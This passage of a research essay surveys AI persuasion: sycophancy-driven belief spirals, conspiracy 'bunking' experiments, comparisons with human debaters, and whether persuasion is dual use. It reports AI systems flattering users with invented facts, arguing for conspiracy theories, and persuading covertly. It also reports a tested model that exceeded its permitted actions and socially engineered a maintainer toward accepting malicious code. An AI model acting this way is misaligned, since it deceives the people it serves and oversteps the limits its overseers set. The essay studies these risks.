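2. The chatbot privately receives two relevant facts, such as the day's headlines. Each one favours the truth with probability 0.6 and the falsehood with probability 0.4.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and may invent it.
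4. The user updates by the odds rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

The sycophantic chatbot aims only to support the user's latest statement. If the user ends up certain of the falsehood, that is a side effect of the chatbot's repeated agreement.

Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from none to all, and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. The simulated users started with 50% confidence in a false claim, and the researchers counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if that confidence ever reached 99%. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it was significantly more common when just 10% of replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half the users spiralled, and users became certain of whichever side they happened to voice first, regardless of the facts.

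A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also caused some spirals, but generally fewer. Sycophancy therefore adds to the harm of made-up facts, because a sycophantic chatbot responds to a user's passing opinion with further evidence for it.

### A worked example

A short calculation, not in the paper, uses these numbers to show why different ways of choosing facts move beliefs in different directions. Each reported fact counts as one step. A step toward the falsehood multiplies the odds the user gives it by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a step toward the truth divides them by 1.5. A chatbot's average push is the average number of steps it causes toward the falsehood per round, minus the average number toward the truth.

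An impartial chatbot reports a fact that favours the falsehood in 40% of rounds and one that favours the truth in 60%, so its push is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.20. A chatbot that argues for the falsehood but may use only true facts needs at least one of the round's two facts to favour the falsehood. Both favour the truth in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of rounds, so it can report a fact that favours the falsehood in the other 64%, and its push is 0.64 − 0.36 = +0.28. A chatbot that argues against the falsehood under the same rule has no fact for its side only when both favour the falsehood, which happens in 16% of rounds, so its push is 0.16 − 0.84 = −0.68. A chatbot that can invent facts can report one that favours its side in every round.

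| How the chatbot chooses | Average push toward the falsehood | Typical confidence in the falsehood after 10 rounds, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Impartially | −0.20 | 31% |
| For the falsehood, true facts only | +0.28 | 76% |
| Against the falsehood, true facts only | −0.68 | 6% |
| For the falsehood, free to invent | +1 | 98% |
| Against the falsehood, free to invent | −1 | 2% |

Chandra and colleagues chose the probabilities arbitrarily, so only the signs and order of the results are meaningful. The order broadly fits the bunking experiments. There, the truth constraint was the only condition in which GPT-4o moved average belief clearly further toward the truth than away from it.

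The calculation predicts that a truth constraint should also weaken debunking somewhat, but the experiments found no clear loss. The constraint may have had little effect on debunking because GPT-4o rarely made false claims when arguing against conspiracy theories, even without it.

If the chatbot can choose among five true facts per round instead of two, its push toward the falsehood rises from 0.28 to 0.84, nearly as high as if it could invent facts. A truth constraint should therefore protect people less as chatbots learn more. Consistent with this, Costello and colleagues found in the fourth bunking experiment that, when arguing for conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief more than Gemini 3 Pro did (23 points versus 16), even though a smaller share of its claims was false (41% versus 89%). The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

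#### When a truthful sycophant becomes harmful

A sycophantic chatbot limited to true facts switches sides with the user. If the user's confidence in the falsehood is q, the user voices it in a share q of rounds and opposes it in the rest. The chatbot's average push is then:

0.28q − 0.68(1 − q) = 0.96q − 0.68

This is negative when q is below about 71% and positive when it is above. So the same chatbot, behaving the same way, moves a doubtful user toward the truth and a fairly convinced one away from it. For a user at 50%, its push is −0.20, the same as an impartial chatbot's.

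This is why spirals can happen even if the chatbot never states a falsehood. Most users who start at 50% will drift toward the truth, but for about 9%, the first three reported facts will all favour the falsehood, raising their confidence in it to 77%. An impartial chatbot would tend to bring these users back, but the truthful sycophant tends to push them further. If the conversation could go on indefinitely, about 15% of the sycophant's users would at some point reach 99% confidence in the falsehood, compared with less than 1% of those talking to an impartial chatbot. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, limiting the sycophant to true facts likewise made spirals rarer but didn't eliminate them.

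The tipping point would be lower for a better-informed sycophant. With five facts to choose from, it falls from 71% to about 54%, so people who only slightly favoured the falsehood would tend to move further toward it.

However, the model assumes every fact is new to the user. People have usually heard the main points for a view they already hold, so an opposing point may move them more. This may explain why a sycophantic chatbot reduced polarisation in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

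#### Signs of a loop in real conversations

The spirals depend on a loop in which the user's statements shape the chatbot's replies and the replies shape the user's next statements. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for such a loop in the chat logs of the 19 people whose delusional conversations Moore and colleagues had described. They compared a statistical model in which the user and the chatbot influenced each other with one in which the chatbot did not influence the user. The two-way model was much better at predicting which messages would endorse a delusion.

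A delusional message from the user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but this effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted nearly twice as long. The largest cumulative effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. The simulated chatbot lacks this effect because it chooses afresh each round. A real user who voices a doubt may therefore get less help than the simulations suggest, since a real chatbot tends to stay consistent with what it has already said.

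These results do not prove causation, because a topic that lasted through a whole conversation could produce delusional messages from both sides without either influencing the other. The researchers point out that an experiment to test this would be unethical.

### Users who know about sycophancy

In another version of Chandra and colleagues' model, the user fully understood how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but had to estimate from the conversation how often it was being sycophantic. Spirals became much rarer but did not disappear. With a chatbot that could invent facts, they were significantly more common than with an impartial one when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher levels, the chatbot agreed so reliably that users detected the sycophancy and discounted what it told them. Sycophancy was harder to detect in a chatbot limited to true facts, and spirals kept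 increasing as that chatbot became more sycophantic.

The worked example helps explain why. A user who is sure of the false claim expects an honest chatbot to support it in 60% of rounds, because that is how often the facts would favour it if it were true. The truthful sycophant supports it in 64% of rounds, a difference nobody could detect in a conversation of ordinary length. The difference becomes obvious only when the user argues the other side. The sycophant would then supply facts supporting that side in 84% of rounds, whereas the user would expect an honest chatbot to do so in only 40%. But a confident user rarely argues the other side. Asking a chatbot for the opposite case is therefore a better test of its honesty than noticing how often it agrees.

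Economists have a similar result, known as Bayesian persuasion, which Kamenica and Gentzkow published in 2011. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) explains that it concerns a sender who decides in advance what a receiver will learn in each possible situation, and a receiver who knows the sender's method. In the usual example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a prosecutor faces a judge who convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. Without evidence, the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor orders a test that comes back positive for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Half of those who test positive are guilty, so the judge correctly puts their chance of guilt at 50% and convicts them all, which is 60% of defendants.

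The judge reasons correctly, and their average belief in guilt is still 30%. But the prosecutor has arranged the evidence so that the judge becomes confident enough to convict in more cases. A sycophantic chatbot can likewise make more people dangerously confident, even if they know how it works.

Real people seem to benefit from warnings even less than the ideal user does. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as justified. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner identifying the chatbot as AI, either alone, with a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or with both that warning and a mention of harm to relationships and well-being.

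The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but they did not significantly change how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. People can evidently trust a chatbot less without resisting its influence more. However, the uncertainty ranges include a small benefit, up to about 0.2 standard deviations on feeling in the right. The experiment concerned personal quarrels, so a warning might work better for factual claims that people can look up.

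### The determinants in order

Five things affect which way a belief moves. Those that can determine the direction by themselves come first, and those that work mainly through the others come last.

The first factor is the operator's instruction, which has the strongest experimental support. In the fourth bunking experiment, depending on the prompt, Claude raised belief by 23 points or lowered it by 17, Gemini raised it by 16 or lowered it by 25, and Grok raised it by 21 or lowered it by 19. GPT-5.2 was the exception. When told to promote a theory, it complied in only 21% of conversations and argued against the theory in 63%.

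The truth constraint comes second because it weakens the case for falsehoods but doesn't determine which side the chatbot argues. The experimental evidence for its effect is good but slightly less direct, because Costello and colleagues recruited the people who talked to the constrained chatbot separately from those who talked to the unconstrained ones. The prediction that the constraint protects people less as a chatbot's knowledge grows is still theoretical.

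The third factor is what training rewards, which affects both how a model responds to a harmful instruction and which side it takes without one. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained paired copies of three open-weight models on simulated feedback, one from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican audience. The copies then gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the model. In every run, the average difference followed party lines. In a smaller test, mixing the two audiences' feedback reduced the divergence from 32% to 4%.

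This is experimental evidence that the source of the feedback can determine which side a model takes. The researchers made the audiences unrealistically one-sided on purpose and did not test whether the trained models changed anyone's beliefs.

The user's starting belief comes fourth because, in the models, it changes the direction only if the chatbot follows the user. A chatbot with a fixed side should push the same way whatever the user thinks. The debunking experiments support this prediction, since Costello and colleagues found that belief fell at every level of starting confidence, including among the most convinced fifth of participants. The falls were not clearly smaller at the top of the scale, although the odds rule implies they should be. Under that rule, a step toward the truth that takes one person from 50% to 40% would take someone at 90% only to about 86%.

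The tipping point for sycophantic chatbots is a prediction that has yet to be tested experimentally. Cheng and You did find that persuasion produced larger gains when listeners started with medium to high confidence in the claim, but their listeners were language models.

Other personal characteristics seem to affect how far a belief moves more than which way it moves. Across the four bunking experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in either direction, and frequent AI users changed theirs less. Political identity made no reliable difference.

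The user's choice of system comes last. It determines which operator's instructions and which company's training a person encounters, so it can matter a great deal, but the evidence that it changes beliefs is the weakest. Törnberg and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid for accurate answers. The systems also treat users differently. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used scripted users who differed only in their stated politics, and found that Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Claude refused to discuss contentious topics with most users, and engaged more with conservatives without accommodating them. These patterns can change between versions of a system.

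However, a like-minded chatbot is not necessarily more persuasive. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots to check political headlines and tested them on 705 Americans. When people could choose, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. But a chatbot's verdict changed people's trust in a headline by a similar amount whether or not they shared its politics.

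When the chatbot called true headlines false, trust in them fell by about 1 point on a five-point scale, roughly as much as it rose when the chatbot called them true. Both chatbots were usually right, so choosing one over the other did little harm in this experiment. The choice would matter more if chatbots gave opposite answers to factual questions.

User feedback could gradually make them do so. In a simulation by Törnberg and colleagues, models attracted politically different users, learned from their feedback and drifted further apart, which separated the users still more. Pooling the feedback largely stopped this. The researchers have not tested whether real people would notice the resulting differences between systems and switch because of them.

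## How strong AI persuasion is, inside and outside experiments

In experiments, chatbots instructed to change people's belief in conspiracy theories often moved it by 10 to 25 points, but most of those experiments didn't compare chatbots with human persuaders. Most of the research that does is about politics, where campaigns already pay people to change minds and researchers know roughly how well adverts work.

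### Chatbots against human persuaders

Older models were about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations between models and people, which could easily be due to chance. But its search ended in May 2025, and the newest model it covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message rather than a conversation. Results varied widely between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model or format.

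In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against much better opponents in four experiments with 6,923 people. The first three measured agreement with British policy proposals, again on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a typed conversation with a human or an AI. A control group again had an unrelated chat.

The human persuaders included random online workers, canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After the debaters lost, 43 returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier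 conversations.

| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching did not significantly improve the debaters' results. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

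The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write at the debaters' length and speed, and it then did no better than the coached debaters. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI had produced 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the AI's claims also fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders and conditions, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

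The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from supplying more information, not from understanding the listener better. The evidence for this is still partly correlational, because slowing the AI changed the length, speed and content of its replies all at once. Typed conversation also suits a language model better than it suits a canvasser who usually works face to face.

#### Real donations

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

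Linch (2026) objects that these donations were fractions of a pound and may not predict larger ones (*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world*, an article for the research organisation Forethought). The objection is fair, since giving away most of an unexpected pound costs very little. Still, the result shows that the AI can affect a choice involving a small amount of real money.

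*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier evidence that an AI's effects on attitudes and actions can be unrelated, and that information-heavy conversations are less effective at producing political action. A large change in reported attitudes is therefore weak evidence that anyone will sign a petition or vote differently.

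### What makes a model more persuasive

Before the contest with the debaters, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had tested which features of a model affect its persuasiveness (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). Their experiments, later published in *Science*, included 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The table gives the approximate gain in persuasion from each change.

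| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of one written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Selecting the replies most likely to persuade (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

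The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. OpenAI's changes to post-training therefore made more difference to persuasiveness than the researchers would expect from making the model ten or even a hundred times larger.

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Strong persuasion therefore does not require one of the largest models, although this method requires training data from many conversations with real people.

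No method of personalisation added more than 1 point. The researchers gave models people's initial ratings and reasons, and in some versions also trained them on details such as age and party. The small gain seems to conflict with the debunking experiments, in which replies addressed each believer's own evidence. It may be that people reveal their reasons during a conversation anyway, so giving them to the model in advance helps little. Policy opinions may also depend less on a single piece of evidence than conspiracy beliefs do.

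### The trade-off with accuracy

Of the 466,769 claims that models made in the 2025 experiments, an AI fact-checker rated 81% as accurate. Its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But the most persuasive settings tended to be less accurate:

- With the prompt to use facts and evidence, 62% of claims by the March 2025 GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. GPT-4.5 fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.
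- The March version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.
- Selecting persuasive replies lowered the accuracy of the open-weight models by 2.2 percentage points.

The researchers estimated that a model with all the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

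Making things up may not be what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. That test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The conspiracy experiments provide better evidence, because requiring the model to be truthful hardly weakened its debunking. The errors may be a by-product of volume, since a model that has to supply more and more facts may run out of ones it knows well.

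The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is also avoidable in some cases. Training open-weight models to imitate successful conversations made their claims 4.9 percentage points more accurate without changing their persuasiveness.

In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were barely more likely to think a persuader had lied when a larger share of its claims was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. A company that rewards a model for changing minds therefore can't rely on the reactions of the model's audience to discourage inaccurate claims.

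### Voters and campaign adverts

Attitudes to candidates may be harder to change than opinions on policies that people have barely considered. Lin and colleagues tested this before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, with more than 5,800 participants (*Nature*, 2025). In the American part, participants talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025).

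Brewminate, a website that republishes news articles, reports the other results. Harris supporters moved just over 2 points toward Trump, and voters in Canada and Poland moved about 10 points on average. In a smaller American experiment on legalising psychedelics, opinions moved by 10 to 14 points. The shifts between Trump and Harris may have been smaller because most voters already knew so much about both candidates. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, also describes the effects on support for candidates as less consistent than those on opinions about issues.

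These effects look large compared with those of campaign adverts, but they measure changes in candidate ratings rather than votes. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which adverts changed vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, an effect that could have been due to chance. Someone can rate a candidate 4 points higher after talking to an AI and still vote for the opponent.

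Direct comparisons have also shifted in AI's favour. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found a chatbot no more persuasive than ordinary campaign material. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign adverts. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

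All of these chatbots had been told to persuade. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* also tested ordinary informational conversations, which did not detectably move people toward the model's own political position. The uncertainty range was narrow enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. A model can therefore be very capable of persuasion but have an effect close to zero on political opinion when it has not been told to persuade, at least in a short conversation.

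### How quickly the effects fade

Most experiments measure opinion minutes after the conversation. When the 2025 team contacted people again after a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues reached 2,782 participants from the 2026 experiments again after five to ten months, most after about ten. In the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the fundraising experiment had another chance to donate about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave then.

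An effect of 1.9 points is much less reason for concern than one of 12.9. A campaign could preserve more of the effect by holding its conversations in the last days before a vote, but anyone who wanted a lasting change of opinion would have to keep talking to people.

Conspiracy beliefs, by contrast, showed no significant recovery two months after debunking. People regularly hear new arguments about taxes and immigration, which may weaken the effect of one conversation, but few hear much about a conspiracy theory they have stopped following.

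### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

A chatbot that people use every day could in principle try to persuade them repeatedly without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

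Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate.

This is the strongest evidence against extrapolating from short experiments, since people used the chatbot for their own purposes over a realistic period. It does not show that covert arguments are weak when people hear them, because the chatbot had to wait for users to raise the subject, and many people may go weeks without asking about economic policy. A company whose chatbot brought up politics unprompted would have more opportunities to persuade users, though they might notice.

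A shopping chatbot always has an opportunity to persuade. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the products as sponsored and told a chatbot to promote them. When the chatbot was also told to hide its intent, 40.7% of people chose a sponsored product, substantially fewer than with unconcealed persuasion but about twice the 20% expected from random choice. Warning people in advance that the chatbot would promote certain products made no significant difference, and more than half of those warned still chose a sponsored product. However, a choice between similar products is much easier to influence than a political opinion.

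Even a 1-point effect could matter if one company reached enough people. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all voters used the same chatbot and half of those users opposed the side the company favoured. If the chatbot won over 1% of these opponents, 0.25% of all votes would switch sides and the gap between the two sides would change by half a percentage point. That would decide only a very close election, and it would happen only if the people who changed their opinion on one policy also changed their vote.

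### Looking for persuasion in the world

Karthik Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) that chatbots have not yet had the visible influence we would expect if they persuade as well as experiments suggest. He accepts the experimental results but calls them "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have volunteered their attention and may not hold their beliefs strongly.

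Tadepalli's main evidence is the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts and acknowledged that these were not very effective. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that Republicans should have beaten their polls if the adverts had won many people over.

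This is weak evidence about chatbots because it concerns adverts made with AI, whereas the large experimental effects came from conversations. Republicans might also have done worse without the adverts, and a four-point polling error would hide a half-point benefit.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how political campaigns gave language models approved material and had them text voters, sometimes to change their minds. These systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. But according to Tadepalli, one campaign found that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, though 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

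Foreign influence operations seem to have done no better. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign has spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But these operations used older models, and the report could not include successful operations that nobody had discovered.

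#### A covert test on Reddit

Results differed in one field test, in which researchers in Zurich secretly posted AI-written arguments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Linch reports that the accounts, which used GPT-4o, changed people's minds more successfully than about 98% of the forum's real users. The AI posed as invented people, including a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after a public outcry.

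Linch considers the test unethical but argues that this makes it more realistic, because a malicious persuader would lie too. However, people on this forum have asked others to change their minds. The result therefore suggests that AI can also persuade willing listeners outside paid surveys, but it is not evidence that AI can persuade people who are unwilling to listen.

People also bring chatbots into public arguments on social media, often to check a claim. These chatbots have less trouble getting attention, since at least one person has asked for the answer. An experiment by He, Horne and Nevo with political headlines suggests that a chatbot's verdict can influence people even when it is wrong. But its participants were there to judge headlines, while someone scrolling through an argument may ignore the chatbot or dismiss it as biased.

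### Why so little is visible

Attention is the best-supported explanation. Following the political scientist John Zaller, Chen, Kalla and colleagues divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Chatbot experiments mostly measure acceptance, because participants are paid to receive the message.

If 1.7% of the campaign's targeted voters reply and each of them moves by 10 points, the average shift among all targeted voters is 0.17 points. If 40% of that shift remains after a month, the average falls to about 0.07 points. The real figure could be lower, since most of those who replied did not stay in the conversation for long.

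Other evidence supports this. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), which asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them, reports penalties both for using AI and for trying to persuade. But how much attention limits persuasion can change. People already choose to talk to chatbots about other things, and a chatbot they consult every day has access to them that a campaign's text message doesn't have.

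Competing messages could hide persuasion even where it works. Participants in an experiment usually hear one side and then rate the issue immediately. In an election, the other party can reply, and if both parties have equally persuasive chatbots, their effects may roughly cancel. The result would show no unusual swing, even though many voters had changed their minds. This explanation is plausible for a contest between well-funded parties, but less so for the midterms, where few campaigns used chatbots and few voters replied to them. Competition also gives no protection on subjects where nobody pays for the opposing case.

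Persuasive effects that fade before election day are also harder to detect in the results, but fading alone can't explain the midterm evidence. Campaigns were texting voters in the last weeks before the vote, so a substantial share of any effect should have remained on election day.

Finally, researchers may be looking for the wrong effect. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University discuss their study of a Russian campaign that spread invented stories about Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Such operations now try to change what people talk about, and rarely what they believe, so the researchers tracked the stories through social media and Google searches. A poll could miss this effect completely.

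Tadepalli limits his argument to politics and social media, but an AI may be able to do harm by persuading only one person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies AI risks, describes such an attempt in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). During a test in the summer of 2026, a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its permitted actions and used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. An attempt like this would not show up in election results. The model also would not have to compete for attention as a campaign does, because the maintainer's job already involves reading messages from strangers.

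## What dual use means and whether persuasion fits

An AI that could persuade a stranger to accept malicious code could use the same ability to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory. Whether this makes persuasion dual use depends on the definition. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which proposes an early warning system for advanced AI, notes that the AI field has no standard definition of "dual use" and that other fields have conflicting ones.

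### How law and philosophy define dual use

In export control, "dual use" refers to things with both civilian and military uses. The European Union's *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021) defines dual-use items this way and expressly includes software and technology. The European Parliament's *List of dual-use items* (2021) adds items that may contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

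Persuasion fits this sense badly. An army might use a chatbot to demoralise an enemy population, but a political campaign, a fraudster or a cult could do harm with the same chatbot and no military purpose. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of dual use in language technology, finds that the EU definition suits only some of the field's projects. However, the EU already controls some technology because of harm outside war. According to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the 2021 regulation introduced controls to prevent the use of cyber-surveillance technology to violate human rights, and a government can use such technology against its own citizens in peacetime.

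American policy on biology comes closer to what people usually mean when they call persuasion dual use. The US government's *Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2014) applies "dual use research" to legitimate research that people could also turn to harm. A narrower class, "dual use research of concern", covers life-science research that could foreseeably produce knowledge or products that others could directly misapply, posing a significant threat to public health or national security, for example. The 2024 version, which the University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research* summarises, covers misuse that requires "no, or only minor, modification". (An executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace that version, according to ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*.)

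The standard example of dual use is an Australian experiment on mousepox, a virus that infects mice. Researchers added a single gene to a mild strain, hoping to control plagues of mice with an infectious contraceptive. *Dual-use decision making* reports that the altered virus killed all the vaccinated mice and 60% of those with genetic resistance. Smallpox is closely related to mousepox, so the same change might produce a smallpox virus that vaccines cannot stop.

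Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, treat harmful and military uses as separate categories. A drug company could release a disease to sell the cure, and an army could study how a germ spreads through the air in order to protect people from it. Miller and Selgelid also distinguish the original researchers, who usually mean well, from secondary users who use the work for other purposes.

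On this account, some harm from chatbots is not a dual-use problem. When a sycophantic chatbot entrenches a user's delusion, the product is defective, but no secondary user has turned a beneficial tool to a harmful purpose. The dual-use argument is about persuasive capacity, so it would apply equally to a model with no faults in its default behavior. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, suggest a looser criterion that includes negligent use. That might cover a company that released a chatbot without testing it for sycophancy.

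A useful definition also has to exclude ordinary tools. Miller (2018), in *Dual Use Science and Technology, Ethics and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, points out that almost everything has both good and bad uses. For example, people farm with machetes, but killers used them in the Rwandan genocide. He favours a definition that requires either the use of weapons, usually weapons of mass destruction, or large-scale harm by other means.

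Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, counts an item as dual use only if there is a high enough risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that someone will use it in an improvised weapon. The classification can therefore change with time and place. In Forge's example, scissors become dual use at airport security and stop being dual use once the passenger leaves baggage claim.

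Persuasion meets Forge's definition of dual use only if an argument can count as a weapon, which stretches the usual meaning of "weapon", but it meets Miller's if it can do harm on a large scale.

### Persuasion beside viruses and software flaws

These definitions all require a real beneficial use, a serious harmful use and little extra work to get from one to the other. The table compares persuasion with the mousepox research and with software that finds security flaws. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, listed automated discovery of such flaws among the dangerous capabilities of dual-use AI models.

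| | Mousepox research | Software that finds security flaws | AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial use | Controlling mouse plagues, understanding related viruses | Repairing flaws before attackers find them | Weakening false beliefs, raising money for charity |
| Harmful use | Making a vaccine-resistant human virus | Breaking into systems | Spreading false beliefs, fraud |
| What misuse still requires | Smallpox samples, a laboratory and skill | A working attack on an unrepaired system | New instructions and an audience |
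| Main defence | Control of samples | A repair that protects everyone who installs it | Corrections that reach each person misled |
| Agreement about which use is harmful | Almost complete | Usually high | Often low |

Persuasion has beneficial uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, says that much of AI's influence on people is benign or beneficial.

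Misuse is also easier than in the mousepox case. Miller and Selgelid note that the genetic technique was in standard textbooks, but smallpox officially exists in only two secure facilities. In the conspiracy experiments, researchers turned a debunking chatbot into a bunking one by changing a few words of its instructions. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) describes an AI that plans arguments, selects evidence and writes rebuttals. Its builders warn that others could combine these functions with personal targeting, or flood online forums with the rebuttals to create a false consensus.

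Finding a security flaw can help an attacker as much as a defender, but a researcher can warn the software's maker privately, and one repair then protects everyone who installs it. Defenders against persuasion lack this advantage because no single correction can protect everyone who might hear a false argument.

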